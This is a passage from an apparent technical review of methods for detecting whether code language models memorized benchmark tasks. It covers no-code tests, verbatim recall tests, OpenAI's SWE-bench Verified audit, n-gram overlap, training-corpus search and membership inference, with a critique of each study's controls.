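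Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasize the stricter measure, which requires the model to name every file that the fix changes. On that measure, the model did over five times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox. The comparison is probably unfair, because BeetleBox fixes seem to change more files, and naming all of them is harder with or without memory. The researchers don't report how many files the fixes change, but the model's scores on the two measures differ by only 8 points on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that most fixes there change a single file. On BeetleBox they differ by 31 points, so the typical fix there probably changes several. If one correct file is enough, the model did 1.7 times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox.

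Giving the model the file list raised its score for finding at least one file by 11 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 52 points on the January issues from SWE-rebench. With the list, it did slightly better on the January issues than on Verified. A list of paths helps much less if the model already knows them. The score on Verified also had less room to rise, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it. The test doesn't show whether the model remembered the benchmark's fixes or just knew the layout of those projects better.

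### Guessable names and general knowledge

A high score without the code is not enough to show that a model remembers the answers. Prathifkumar and colleagues tested two models on SWE-rebench issues from 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, so the models could not have remembered the fixes. From the issue text alone, the models still named at least one correct file for 30% to 39% of the issues. Some of these files may have been mentioned in the issues, and the models may have known or guessed others. These results suggest that a model can find the faulty file from so little information without remembering the fix, which Prathifkumar and colleagues consider logically impossible.

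A model can easily guess answers when a project follows common conventions. For instance, a command-line program often has a `cli.py`. The model can also use general programming knowledge to answer questions about design. If asked why a program waits longer after each failed request, it can reply that this avoids overloading the server, whatever the project.

This makes one of Zhang and colleagues' findings hard to interpret. Questions starting with "why" had the highest no-code score, 0.54, compared with 0.48 to 0.50 for "what", "where" and "how" questions. They conclude that models are most likely to have memorized the reasons behind a design. But those reasons are also the easiest to work out from general knowledge, and the difference in scores is small.

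Details that are hard to guess are better evidence of prior knowledge. The reference answer to the SymPy question mentions the files `trigonometric.py` and `_trigonometric_special.py`. A model could easily guess the first for a mathematics package. If it gives the second, with the correct folder and without access to the code, it has probably seen the name before. Testers can mark such details in the reference answers before running the test and count them separately. Asking the same kinds of questions about a project the model cannot know also helps, because its score there shows how well it can do by guessing.

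A model may have prior knowledge of a project even if it scores low without the code. It may fail to name a function when asked, but recognize it in the source file and recall how it works.

### Questions from before and after the training cutoff

Comparing no-code scores on older and newer questions should help to separate memory from guessing, because a model can guess on both but can remember only the older ones. *Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with StackRepoQA, a dataset that links 1,318 Stack Overflow questions, and the answers their askers accepted, to 134 open-source Java projects. The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on 482 of the questions, from 49 projects. Both models then graded the answers from 1 to 10 against the accepted ones.

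Without access to the projects, Claude averaged 6.59 on questions from before its training cutoff and 5.44 on later ones. GPT-4o's average fell from 6.97 to 5.97. Some answers also repeated the accepted answer almost word for word, including distinctive phrases such as "Stateful Behaviour", so memory probably explains part of the drop.

Newer questions may also be harder, which would fit another result in the paper. When Claude could search the project's code, its average rose by 0.41 on the older questions and by 0.24 on the newer ones. If missing knowledge were the main problem with the newer questions, access to the code should have helped more with them. It may not have because many of the questions are about configuration or using several tools together, which the code of one project may not explain.

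Alebachew and colleagues put GPT-4o's training cutoff at June 1, 2024, but they tested the version released in May 2024. The real cutoff must have been earlier, so the model may never have seen some of the questions they counted as old. This would tend to make the drop look smaller than it was.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

A tester can try to control for prior knowledge by giving the model the code and telling it not to use what it already knows. Alebachew and colleagues tried this with Claude, which had tools for searching a project's files and a map of how its code is connected. Claude's answers to questions about the project averaged 6.95 when it could also use its own knowledge and 6.11 when it was told to rely only on what the tools returned. (The paper's text gives 6.07 instead of 6.95, but 6.07 appears to be the average for Claude and GPT-4o together.) The researchers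 take the drop as evidence that the model had memorized answers.

The drop shows that the instruction changed Claude's answers, but not that Claude stopped using what it knew. Some of the questions offer a way to check. The team had matched questions to projects by searching for the project's name, and 249 of the 1,318 questions turned out to be about something else. The project's code is almost no use for answering these, so a model that relied only on the code should have scored close to the minimum, but Claude averaged 5.60.

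It is unclear whether the instruction lowered Claude's score on these unrelated questions, because one table gives the average without it as 5.43 and another as about 6.20. Either Claude kept using its own knowledge, or the graders gave middling scores to answers with little content. In either case, the instruction is useless as a control in this test.

Other research also suggests that models don't reliably follow such instructions. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested whether models playing a character could avoid using information that the character had no way of perceiving. The 11 open-weight models used it in most of their replies, even though most of them could correctly say what the character perceived. Most of the proprietary models kept to the limits, but for some models success depended on incidental details such as the layout of the prompt. The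 results may not carry over exactly, because the forbidden information was in the prompt and not in the training data. Still, a tester can't assume that an instruction that works for one model will work for another.

*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) describes a direct test of whether a model can ignore its prior knowledge. The prompt states that a simulated person doesn't know an item, and the study compares the model's responses to that item with its responses to a matched "twin". If the model ignores what it knows about the real item, the two sets of responses should be similar.

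For questions about code, an easier way to check whether a model follows the instruction not to use prior knowledge is to give it the instruction and the questions without the code. It should answer "I don't know" or do no better than chance. If it still gives correct, specific answers, the instruction has failed. But a model that passes may still use its memory when it has the code, for instance to choose which file to open first, so the instruction can't replace a no-code condition.

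### Removing questions that models can answer

Some testers use the no-code condition to choose their questions. Lyu and colleagues wanted questions that a model could answer only by exploring the code. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write questions about little-known projects, then had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer them without the code. A grading model compared their answers with reference answers based on the repository.

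Because some models score higher than others overall, the team standardized the scores. For each question, they took a model's average score over several runs, subtracted the model's average over all questions and divided by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its scores vary:

*z* = (score on this question − model's average) / model's standard deviation

A question's difficulty is the average of the three *z* values with the sign reversed. If the models score 1.2, 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations above their own averages on a question, its difficulty is −0.9. The team removed low-difficulty questions and, after further selection and human checks, kept 260 questions from 26 projects.

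The filter only ranks questions against one another, so even if the models could answer most of them without the code, the ones they answered slightly less well would still count as difficult. A tester who wants to exclude remembered answers should therefore also drop any question whose correctness score without the code is above a fixed limit.

Filtering out the questions that a model answers correctly without the code also makes the code appear more helpful than it is. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly without the code and an 80% chance with it, a true difference of 30 points. A tester asks 100 questions once without the code and keeps the 50 or so that the model got wrong. The recorded no-code score on those questions is 0%, so the difference appears to be 80 points. If the tester asked them again without the code, the model would get about half of them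 right.

Real questions also differ in how easily a model can answer them from memory, so a filter finds some that are hard to answer without the code. New runs on the kept questions remove the effect of luck, and the remaining difference between scores with and without the code is real for those questions. It is still a poor estimate of how much code access helps with questions about these projects in general, because the tester has removed the questions where access helps least.

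Lyu and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 27.69 out of 50 without the code and 40.67 as an agent with access to it. They take the 13-point difference as confirmation that the questions require exploring the code. But Claude was one of the three models used to filter the questions, so the filtering itself produced some of the difference. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, which were not used in the filtering, improved by 9.7 and 11.1 points. Their gains are better estimates of how much access to the code helps on the selected questions, although models also differ in how well they use a repository. GPT-4o, which was also used in the filtering, improved by only 6.5 points.

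Gemini 2.5 Pro's no-code score may also result from the filter. Gemini scored 25.48, below the 26.61 of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that was not used for filtering. Removing the questions that Gemini answered well would produce this kind of reversal, though the grader's preferences could too.

A tester can limit these problems by filtering questions with one group of models and reporting results for another. The tester should then rerun the no-code condition on the remaining questions, and report the number removed and the results before filtering. The tester also has to repeat the no-code run for each new model, since a model trained two years after GPT-4o may be able to answer questions from memory that GPT-4o could not.

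## Testing whether the model can recite code and fixes

A model that answers correctly without seeing the code may have guessed. It is much less likely to have guessed if it reproduces a long passage of the project's code word for word, so testers also check for verbatim recall, which can be very direct evidence of prior knowledge. But a model can predict short pieces of code it has never seen, and a careless prompt can reveal the passage the model is supposed to remember.

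### Three ways to test for recall

In prefix completion, the tester switches off all tools, shows the model a file up to a chosen line, asks it to continue and compares its continuation with the original lines. Ending the excerpt after the first few lines is usually a mistake, because many files open with the same licence notice and similar imports. To test whether the model remembers a fix, the tester ends the excerpt just before a line that the fix changed.

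In function reproduction, the tester replaces a function in a file with a marker and asks the model to write the missing function. The model still sees the rest of the file and can infer much about the function from the code that calls it, so some similarity to the original is normal even if the model has not memorized it.

A staged reveal starts with little more than a task's identifier. The tester adds details of the issue one at a time, from general to specific, and after each one prompts the model to recall the task and its fix. A correct detail that the prompt has not yet given is evidence of prior knowledge. For the Django username bug, the first clue might be that the issue concerns user accounts, and the second that it concerns the pattern for valid usernames. If the model then answers that the fix replaced `$` with `\Z`, the fix was probably in its training data. The same answer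 is much weaker evidence once the prompt mentions the stray line break, because many Python programmers would suggest `\Z` for that problem.

### Measuring overlap

An exact match is easy to interpret, but a single renamed variable prevents it. Many testers therefore measure n-gram overlap, which gives partial credit. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens, and the overlap is the share of such runs in the model's output that also occur in the reference code:

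overlap = matching n-grams in the output / all n-grams in the output

Suppose the reference is the check that Django's developers added to `authenticate`, and the model writes something slightly different:

- Reference: `if username is None or password is None: return`
- Model: `if username is None or not password: return`

If each word and the colon count as one token, the model's line has nine tokens and five runs of five. Only `if username is None or` also occurs in the reference, so the overlap is 1/5, or 20%. If the model instead copied the reference but wrote `and` for `or`, its line would have six runs of five, five of them containing the wrong word, and the overlap would be 1/6, or 17%. The two scores are almost the same because overlap measures wording and not meaning, yet the first line does nearly what Django's does (it also rejects an empty password) and the second does something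 quite different.

The formula also divides by the length of the model's output, so a model that writes one correct line of a 50-line function and stops can score 100%. Liang and colleagues use this measure with runs of five. They count a repeated run only as often as it occurs in the reference, so a model can't raise its score by repeating a common line.

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) puts the accepted minimum for showing memorization of prose at 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper criticizes a study of memorized books for counting five-word matches. These are far too short to show memorization, because they can be ordinary phrases like "two cups on the table".

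Even requiring an exact match of ten tokens produces many false alarms. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) had OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, continue passages from Wikipedia. It reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for about 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and about 1.8% of comparable passages it had not, so about a quarter of the apparent recall was predictable text. The problem may be worse for code, which is more predictable and repetitive than natural language (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026).

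A five-token overlap score is therefore useful only for comparing code that a model may have seen with similar code that it has not seen.

### Rebuilding functions and continuing files

Liang and colleagues made such a comparison using function reproduction. They gave eight models the issue text and the file that needed fixing, without the functions that the fix changed. They describe this as a test without function signatures, but the prompt gave each function's name and path, for example `get_tags` in `sklearn/utils/_tags.py`. The table shows the five-token overlap with the fixed functions and the share of tasks with an exact match in the prefix-completion test.

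| Model | Overlap, SWE-bench Verified | Overlap, newer issues from the same projects | Exact match from preceding lines, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 34.9% | 18.2% | 31.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27.6% | 16.5% | 21.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.5% | 11.1% | 12.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.0% | 9.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 13.9% | 8.0% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12.7% | 7.7% | 18.2% |
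| GPT-4.1 | 8.3% | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| o3-mini | 3.6% | 2.1% | 11.7% |

Every model's overlap was 1.4 to 1.9 times as high on SWE-bench Verified as on the newer issues. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized the benchmark's solutions, but they did not match the two sets of functions for length or predictability. Most of the text in a repaired function also usually predates the fix, so a model can score well by remembering the earlier version.

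To separate the two, they also measured the overlap with the unfixed function and subtracted it from the overlap with the fixed one. A positive difference means the model's version is closer to the fixed function. For Claude 4 Opus, the difference was 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified and −2.0 points on the newer issues. Six of the eight models had a negative difference on the newer issues, which suggests these models had learned the old function but not the fix.

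These figures also imply that Claude 4 Opus's overlap with the *unfixed* functions was about 29% on SWE-bench Verified and 20% on the newer issues. So roughly half of the 17-point gap in the table also appears with the unfixed code, and memory of the fixes can't explain that half. The model may know the older code better, or the functions in SWE-bench Verified may be easier to predict.

The difference between the two overlaps can also reflect skill at fixing bugs as well as memory, because the model has read the issue and is trying to fix the bug. GPT-4.1 came closer to the fix on the 75 C# tasks (4.7 points) than on SWE-bench Verified (0.8 points). Liang and colleagues suggest that its training data may have included more of the C# code, but those fixes may have been easier to work out from the issues. A more sensitive test would score only the lines the fix changed, since the other lines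 are the same in both versions.

The exact matches in the last column can't be compared with results on other benchmarks, because the team ran prefix completion only on SWE-bench Verified. A fix with several short pieces also gave a model several chances to match one. The rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus could mean that newer models memorize more, as the researchers suggest, or that they predict better what a programmer would write next. The models also rank differently on the two tests. GPT-4.1 had more exact matches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but less than half its overlap.

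Even when a model recites a fix from memory, it may not have learned it from the benchmark. Fixed code usually stays in a project for years, so the model can learn it from any later copy. Formatting sometimes helps to date the copy. If the project switched from single to double quotation marks after the fix, a line recited with single quotation marks probably comes from the patch itself or from a copy made before the switch.

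### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in ordinary test runs, such as the one in which GPT-5.2 recalled Django's `edit_only` parameter. This is evidence of familiarity with the project, but not necessarily of memory of the fix. OpenAI then used one model to question others about each task in SWE-bench Verified, to look for recall more systematically.

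GPT-5 questioned three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It received a task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to get details of the task out of the model under test. It could change its questions, the model's general instructions and the opening words of the model's reply. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new, task-specific information had appeared and rated the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". In the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself, and people reviewed the examples before publication.

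One of them concerns Astropy, a Python package for astronomy. GPT-5 gave Claude Opus 4.5 the task's identifier and said the issue was about no longer converting a certain kind of array automatically. It asked for the file, the function, a comment in the code and the lines below it. Claude named `astropy/table/table.py` and `_convert_data_to_col`, and reproduced the comment and four lines of code exactly. Together they come to nearly 60 tokens, counting each name and punctuation mark as one. GPT-5 had revealed that the code contained a condition with a comment above it, but not the wording of either.

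This is convincing evidence that the model recalled code verbatim, but perhaps not that it recalled the fix. The fix deleted those lines, so a model trained on an older copy of Astropy could have recited them without seeing the benchmark or the fix.

Gemini's answer about the Django username bug is better evidence that a model had seen the change itself. Besides the old and new patterns, it gave the correct line numbers for both edits, which would be very hard to guess. GPT-5.2's version of the `authenticate` fix is weaker evidence because the prompt already included the hint that Django shouldn't query the database when `username` is `None`, and an early return is the obvious way to do that. Only the check on the password went beyond the hint.

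OpenAI published these examples but no overall rate, so the audit doesn't show how many of the 500 tasks a model could recite. It also doesn't describe a control with tasks that the models could not have seen. Such a control matters because a model can guess in each of the 15 turns. If a model had a 5% chance of guessing a detail correctly in each turn, independently of the others, it would succeed at least once in 54% of conversations.

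The company withdrew from SWE-bench Verified partly because of this audit and partly because of faulty tasks. Engineers had examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them. As with `edit_only`, such faults can reward memory. In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function, `get_annotation`, whose name does not appear in the issue. However, a model might also guess the name from `get_visibility`, a function in the same file.

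OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same audit found fewer and milder cases there, and no model recited a complete gold patch. This may be partly because SWE-bench Pro's patches are larger and so harder to recite in full.

### A staged reveal with human judges

In their staged reveal, Chen and colleagues used human experts instead of a questioning model. After each round, the experts either revealed another piece of the issue or asked the tested model for more concrete details.

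The experiment found some recall on more than 65% of tasks for every model, and recall of patch or test details on more than 18%. OpenAI's audit did not give such rates. But a model can often name the right file without remembering the fix, as the no-code tests on newer issues showed. Even patch details do not always prove memory, because a model may be able to work out a short fix from the issue once most of its text is visible. A tester should therefore record the round in which each detail appeared as well as the final grade.

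The experts also knew the right answer and decided when to press for more, which could have made them generous. Chen and colleagues used newer tasks as a control in their later experiments with disguised projects, but they describe no recall test on such tasks. Without one, we can't tell how much of the 65% or the 18% the same experts would have found in models that had never seen the fixes.

### Copying during ordinary tasks

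A model may also reproduce code from memory without being asked to. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 186 tasks that each require a model to build an entire project from a written specification. The model starts with an empty folder and no internet access, and succeeds only if its program passes every hidden test. Each specification describes a real public project that the model may have seen in training. The median project has about 7,400 lines of code.

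The team compared the finished code with the original using runs of 12 tokens. Their measure, containment, is the same as the n-gram overlap described above. The table shows some of the 13 models.

| Model | Highest overlap on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 | 67.7% |
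| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 | 51.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 4 | 2 | 42.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 2 | 1 | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 0 | 0 | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.4% | 0 | 0 | 61.2% |

The other six models never exceeded 32% overlap with the original code. This is some of the best available evidence of verbatim recall, because the models that copied little serve as a baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61% of the tasks without exceeding 15% overlap on any of them, so a correct program doesn't have to look like the original, and an overlap above 90% is very hard to explain except by memorization.

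Copying did not clearly help the models succeed. Ding and colleagues found that the success rate on tasks with more than 50% overlap, compared with the rest, was 0.6 points lower for Fable 5, 9.6 points higher for Opus 5 and 5.3 points higher for Opus 4.8. They conclude that high overlap is far from a guarantee of success. But with only 25 high-overlap tasks, the standard error of the difference for Opus 5 is about 10 points, so the results don't rule out a substantial benefit. The copied projects may also have been harder than the others, so a better comparison would check whether Opus 5 beats GPT-5.6 Sol by more on the projects Opus 5 copied than on the rest.

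A model's code can also overlap heavily with the original without reproducing the whole project. The models usually wrote far less code than the original contained, and a program made up entirely of copied code can still lack a feature the tests require.

When agents work on an existing codebase, their solutions may look quite different from the reference code. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared the two for successful solutions to code-reorganization and test-writing tasks, and found similarity well below what verbatim recall would produce. On the test-writing tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.10 and 0.16 on the two similarity measures. *SWE Atlas* notes that this doesn't rule out contamination, since a model may remember how a solution works and write its own version.

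Anthropic also used similarity to known solutions to screen Claude Mythos Preview's SWE-bench results for signs of memorization, then recalculated the scores without the suspicious tasks. The model had originally led Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and 24.4 on SWE-bench Pro. A deliberately strict setting removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark and reduced the model's lead by at most 3.5 points. The company concluded that memorization did not explain the improvement, although the new model may have memorized some of the harder tasks. This check depends on how well the detectors identify remembered fixes that the model has rewritten.

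### Remembering what code does

Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, studied models that reproduce the behaviour of a function but not its text. Under their definition, a model has memorized a function in this way if three conditions hold:

- The model's version behaves like the original on at least 80% of test inputs.
- Its text is not very similar to the original, with a score below 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1.
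- A reference model that has not trained on the function fails to produce a version with the same behaviour.

The last condition is meant to exclude functions that any capable model could write. In most tests, the reference model was a version of the same model saved before it trained on the data in question.

The team took functions of 10 to 50 lines from the training data and kept those with meaningful logic, such as hard-coded business rules. Each model received up to 250 tokens of the preceding code and the function's signature (its name and inputs), but not the function's description. A coding agent then ran the original and the models' versions on about ten inputs and compared everything they did, including return values, errors and changes to files. The inputs had to cause at least 80% of the original's lines to run and produce at least two different results.

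In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo-3-32B's version had a completely different structure and a BLEU score of only 0.26. But it contained the same values, and its output matched the original's on 80% of the inputs, compared with none for the reference model's version.

Across four models and five programming languages, between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. For OLMo-3-32B, a text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the behavioural test flagged, and 66.9% of the functions that the text comparison flagged did not behave like the original. A tester who relies on n-gram overlap can therefore miss remembered logic and mistake familiar-looking code for a remembered solution.

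This method can overstate how much a model remembers of particular functions. The later version of a model has trained on more than the functions under test, so it may succeed where the earlier one fails because it is better at programming. The functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced only in behaviour had an average of 83 near-equivalents in the training data, compared with 14 for the rest, so some of what looks like memory of a particular function may be knowledge of a common solution.

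Companies don't usually release earlier versions of their commercial models, so most testers can't apply the third condition. They can instead run the same test on functions written after the training cutoff and see how often the model reproduces their behaviour. Running the code is slow, at two to five minutes per function. Meeus and colleagues found that the best judge model identified 68% of the behavioural matches and wrongly flagged 1% of the other functions. Since only about 2% of the functions were matches, 1,000 functions would yield about 13 correct flags and 10 false ones. A judge is therefore best used to choose which functions to run.

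### Negative controls

Any recall test needs a negative control, a case in which the model cannot remember the answer. When Cooper and colleagues told a model to repeat a given text, it reproduced passages from its training data almost perfectly, but it did just as well with passages it had never seen, because the text was in the prompt. The same comparison can reveal when a prompt gives away the answer less obviously.

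As a control, the tester can ask the model about tasks that don't exist. A SWE-bench identifier combines a project with the number of a pull request, so the tester can make one up after checking that the project has no pull request with that number. The model may respond by describing a plausible bug and confidently presenting a patch. For a made-up Django task, the tester then gives the judge the gold patch of a real Django task as the reference, to see whether the judge mistakes the model's answer for recall.

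Tests of the judge should also include difficult cases, such as a fix to a neighbouring function. *From Small to Large* (2026) used a judge model to decide whether reconstructed medical exam questions meant the same thing as the originals. The judge rejected all 156 random mismatches, but on a larger set of pairs that people had also rated, it wrongly accepted about 4% of those that didn't match.

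The tester can also ask about real tasks with the correct identifier, a wrong one and none. If the correct identifier makes no difference, the model is probably working from the rest of the prompt. The medical study did something similar by naming the source of the questions in some prompts. The models reproduced the original wording about equally closely either way, with average similarity scores of 22.4 and 22.3 out of 100.

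Code written after the training cutoff shows how much similarity to expect without memory. It should come from the same project and resemble the older code in length, type and difficulty, and the prompts must be the same. The tester should also search for older versions of each function, since programmers often adapt existing code. With enough newer functions, one can calculate how unusual a score is, using a formula from Cooper and colleagues:

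*p* = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (number of controls + 1)

Suppose a model's version of an old function overlaps 60% with the original, and 2 of 99 newer control functions score at least that high. Then *p* is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 3%, so a score this high would be rare without memory. With only 19 controls, *p* cannot be lower than 1/20, or 5%. A tester who applies a 5% limit to 500 tasks should expect about 25 false alarms even if the model remembers nothing.

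When another model generates the questions, as in OpenAI's audit, the best control is to give the questioner a false answer. The tester could change the Astropy patch to put the code in an invented function, `_prepare_column`, under a different comment. If the model under test then names `_prepare_column`, the questions must have leaked it. The judge should check for the false details in the same way as real ones, and the rate at which it finds them shows how much leaking and guessing contribute. If the model gives the real function name and comment, that is unusually strong evidence of memory, because the questioner never had them.

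### When a model fails to recite

A model's failure to recite code is weak evidence that it doesn't know the code. Cooper and colleagues explain that models do not memorize everything they train on, and that a given prompt does not bring out everything they have memorized.

Standard tests are especially likely to miss what chat models have memorized. Cooper notes that these models tend not to reproduce training text under such tests, but that further training or prompts designed to get around their restrictions can make them do so. Other researchers used this approach on ChatGPT, which then reproduced passages from *New York Times* articles. A model may also refuse to recite code for copyright reasons, so testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

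A recall test can miss memorized text if it always takes the model's most likely next token, as many tests do. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) gives an example in which the correct token at one point was only the second most likely, so the rest of the output diverged from the original. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities and repeating the question several times will sometimes get past such a point. The controls then need the same number of attempts, because repetition also gives the model more chances to guess correctly.

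Finally, a model can use knowledge that it would never recite. GPT-5.2 mentioned `edit_only` while working on a task for which the parameter was useful. If a tester had asked it to reproduce the gold patch and it had failed, the test would have missed this knowledge, even though the model needed it to pass the task. A tester who finds no recall should therefore report the prompts and the number of attempts, and not describe the project as unknown to the model.

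## Evidence from token probabilities, training data and small changes to the prompt

A model that fails to recite a fix may still have learned it, so testers also look for other evidence. They can search the training data for the test material, measure how confidently the model predicts it, or change the prompt slightly and see what happens to the answers. These methods need different kinds of access:

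| Method | What the tester needs | What a positive result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus search | The training data, or a similar public collection | The model could have learned the material |
| Membership inference | The probability the model gives to each token of a text | The model finds the text unusually predictable |
| Order test | The same probabilities, for a whole benchmark | The model trained on the benchmark in its published order |
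| Small changes to the prompt | Only the model's answers | The answers depend on particular names or wording |

Small changes to the prompt are often the only method testers can use on commercial models. Companies rarely publish their training data, and De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) could not calculate the necessary probabilities for GPT-4o or Claude in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*.

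### Searching the training data

The simplest search looks for runs of tokens that occur in both the test and the training data. *CODECLEANER* (2024), for example, looks for runs of 50 tokens. One renamed variable can break such a run, so many researchers search for near-duplicates instead, using Jaccard similarity (the share of short runs that two texts have in common). *TRACER* (2026) also describes searches that compare the meaning of two texts, and others that use a language model to check possible matches.

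*LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) searched the training data of StarCoder, an open code model, for near-copies of tasks from 83 benchmarks. The data included 46 million files in Python, Java and C/C++. The team used short fingerprints of each text to find likely matches, and flagged pairs with a Jaccard similarity above 0.7. Two people checked each flagged pair, and a third settled disagreements. Fewer than 30% of the flagged pairs were real duplicates. For one Java benchmark, all 1,330 flagged pairs were false alarms, so an automatic count without human checks can be badly wrong.

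On average, 4.8% of the tasks in a Python benchmark had a near-copy in the training data, compared with 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C/C++. The Python average falls to about 2% without QuixBugs, a set of 40 small programs that someone had copied whole into a public repository. In SWE-bench Verified, 53 of the 500 tasks (10.6%) had near-copies. The 10.8% reported for APPS, a set of programming exercises, appears to be a mistake, because 108 of its 10,000 problems is 1.1%.

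Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, checked instead whether a benchmark's projects were in The Stack, the public collection from which StarCoder's data came. The results look very different:

| Benchmark | Projects in the first version of The Stack | Tasks with a near-copy in StarCoder's data |
|---|---|---|
| BugsInPy | 94.1% | 11.0% |
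| SWE-bench | 83.3% (smaller "Lite" version) | 8.7% |
| Defects4J | 80.0% | 0.4% |
| GitBug-Java | 61.1% | 0% |

A training collection can contain a project without containing a particular fix. For example, StarCoder's data ends in 2022, so it can't contain the fixes for the bugs in GitBug-Java, which are from 2023. The cutoff date can't explain the result for Defects4J, the most widely used collection of Java bugs, because Defects4J first appeared in 2014.

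The search method may explain the 0.4% figure for Defects4J. Suppose a function contains 200 different two-token runs and the file it comes from contains 4,000. Their Jaccard similarity is 200/4,000, or 5%, even though the file contains the entire function, so a search with a 70% threshold would miss the match. If Zhou and colleagues compared short excerpts from Defects4J with whole files, 0.4% is probably far too low. A tester can avoid this problem by calculating what share of the excerpt's runs occur in the training file.

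*AgentSeal*, an open-source audit tool, searched for material from all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Many of the benchmark's projects have licences that may discourage companies from training on them, but copies of the code also circulate elsewhere. The audit found:

- 12 tasks whose content matched an index of public code that comes with the tool;
- 76 probable matches with The Stack v2, using a compact lookup table that sometimes gives false matches (the tool's makers call these "source repositories", but they may mean tasks);
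- 234 tasks (32%) with gold patch text in other public repositories;
- 148 tasks (20%) whose hidden test code is visible in the original pull request.

The 32% is not a contamination rate, because some of the copies may be newer than a model's training cutoff (the audit had no dates for them) and some may come from people who were running the benchmark. The 12 matches with the index are more direct evidence, but their number depends on what the index contains.

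Searching a training corpus can show that a model was exposed to a solution, but not that it memorized it. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) describes a problem that StarCoderBase failed even though similar solutions appeared at least ten times in its training data.

Exposure can still raise scores, even when a model fails most of the problems that had near-copies in its training data. Zhou and colleagues found that on the first attempt, StarCoder-7B solved 4.4% of such problems in the APPS test set and 0.9% of the others. They conclude that leaked problems significantly inflate scores. But APPS has at most 108 leaked problems, so 4.4% is fewer than five, and widely copied problems may also be easier.

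*Model See, Model Do?* (2026) searched models' training data for simple bugs and their fixes, then checked which version the models produced. Models were much more likely to reproduce a bug if the buggy version was in their training data, but only slightly more likely to write the fix if the fix was there. A tester who finds a fix in the training data therefore can't assume that it helped the model.

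### How confidently the model predicts the code

Without the training data, a tester can try to infer what was in it from the model's confidence, a method called membership inference. The idea, as *Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* (2026) explains, is that a model should predict code it has trained on more confidently than unseen code. The usual measure is the average negative log-likelihood (NLL):

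NLL = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

Here *n* is the number of tokens, and *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower NLL means the model predicted the text better. Perplexity, another common measure, is *e* raised to the power of the NLL.

Ramos and colleagues calculated the negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token of the fixed files in several benchmarks. CodeGen, a 2022 model, had an NLL of only 0.15 on Defects4J, a typical probability of *e*^−0.15, or 86%, for each token. Its NLL on Java projects from 2024 was 5.6 times as high, a typical probability of about 43%. CodeGen also continued one of the Defects4J files word for word, including the comments, so memorization is a good explanation for its low NLL on that benchmark.

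For newer models, the NLL is harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 70B's NLL was only 1.27 times as high on GitBug-Java as on Defects4J. Ramos and colleagues take the small difference as a sign that models with more training data memorize less. But a model that is good at predicting all code would also show a small difference, even if it remembered Defects4J well. The team acknowledges a similar weakness in the comparison with new projects, which may contain a different kind of code.

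Repetitive code causes many false positives because the rules of the language or convention make much of it predictable. Suppose a function has 50 tokens, and the model gives 45 routine ones a probability of 99% each and five distinctive ones, such as an unusual constant, only 5% each. The NLL is 0.31, which looks like strong familiarity, since Gemma 2 27B, another open model, had an NLL of 0.38 on Defects4J. But the model predicted the distinctive tokens poorly, and those are the better evidence of whether it had memorized the function.

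One remedy is to average only the least likely tokens. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) uses the lowest 20%. In the example, that 20% consists of the five distinctive tokens and five routine ones. Their average NLL is 1.50, so the text no longer looks familiar. *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs* (2025) instead leaves out tokens that the syntax requires, such as the colon that ends the first line of a Python function.

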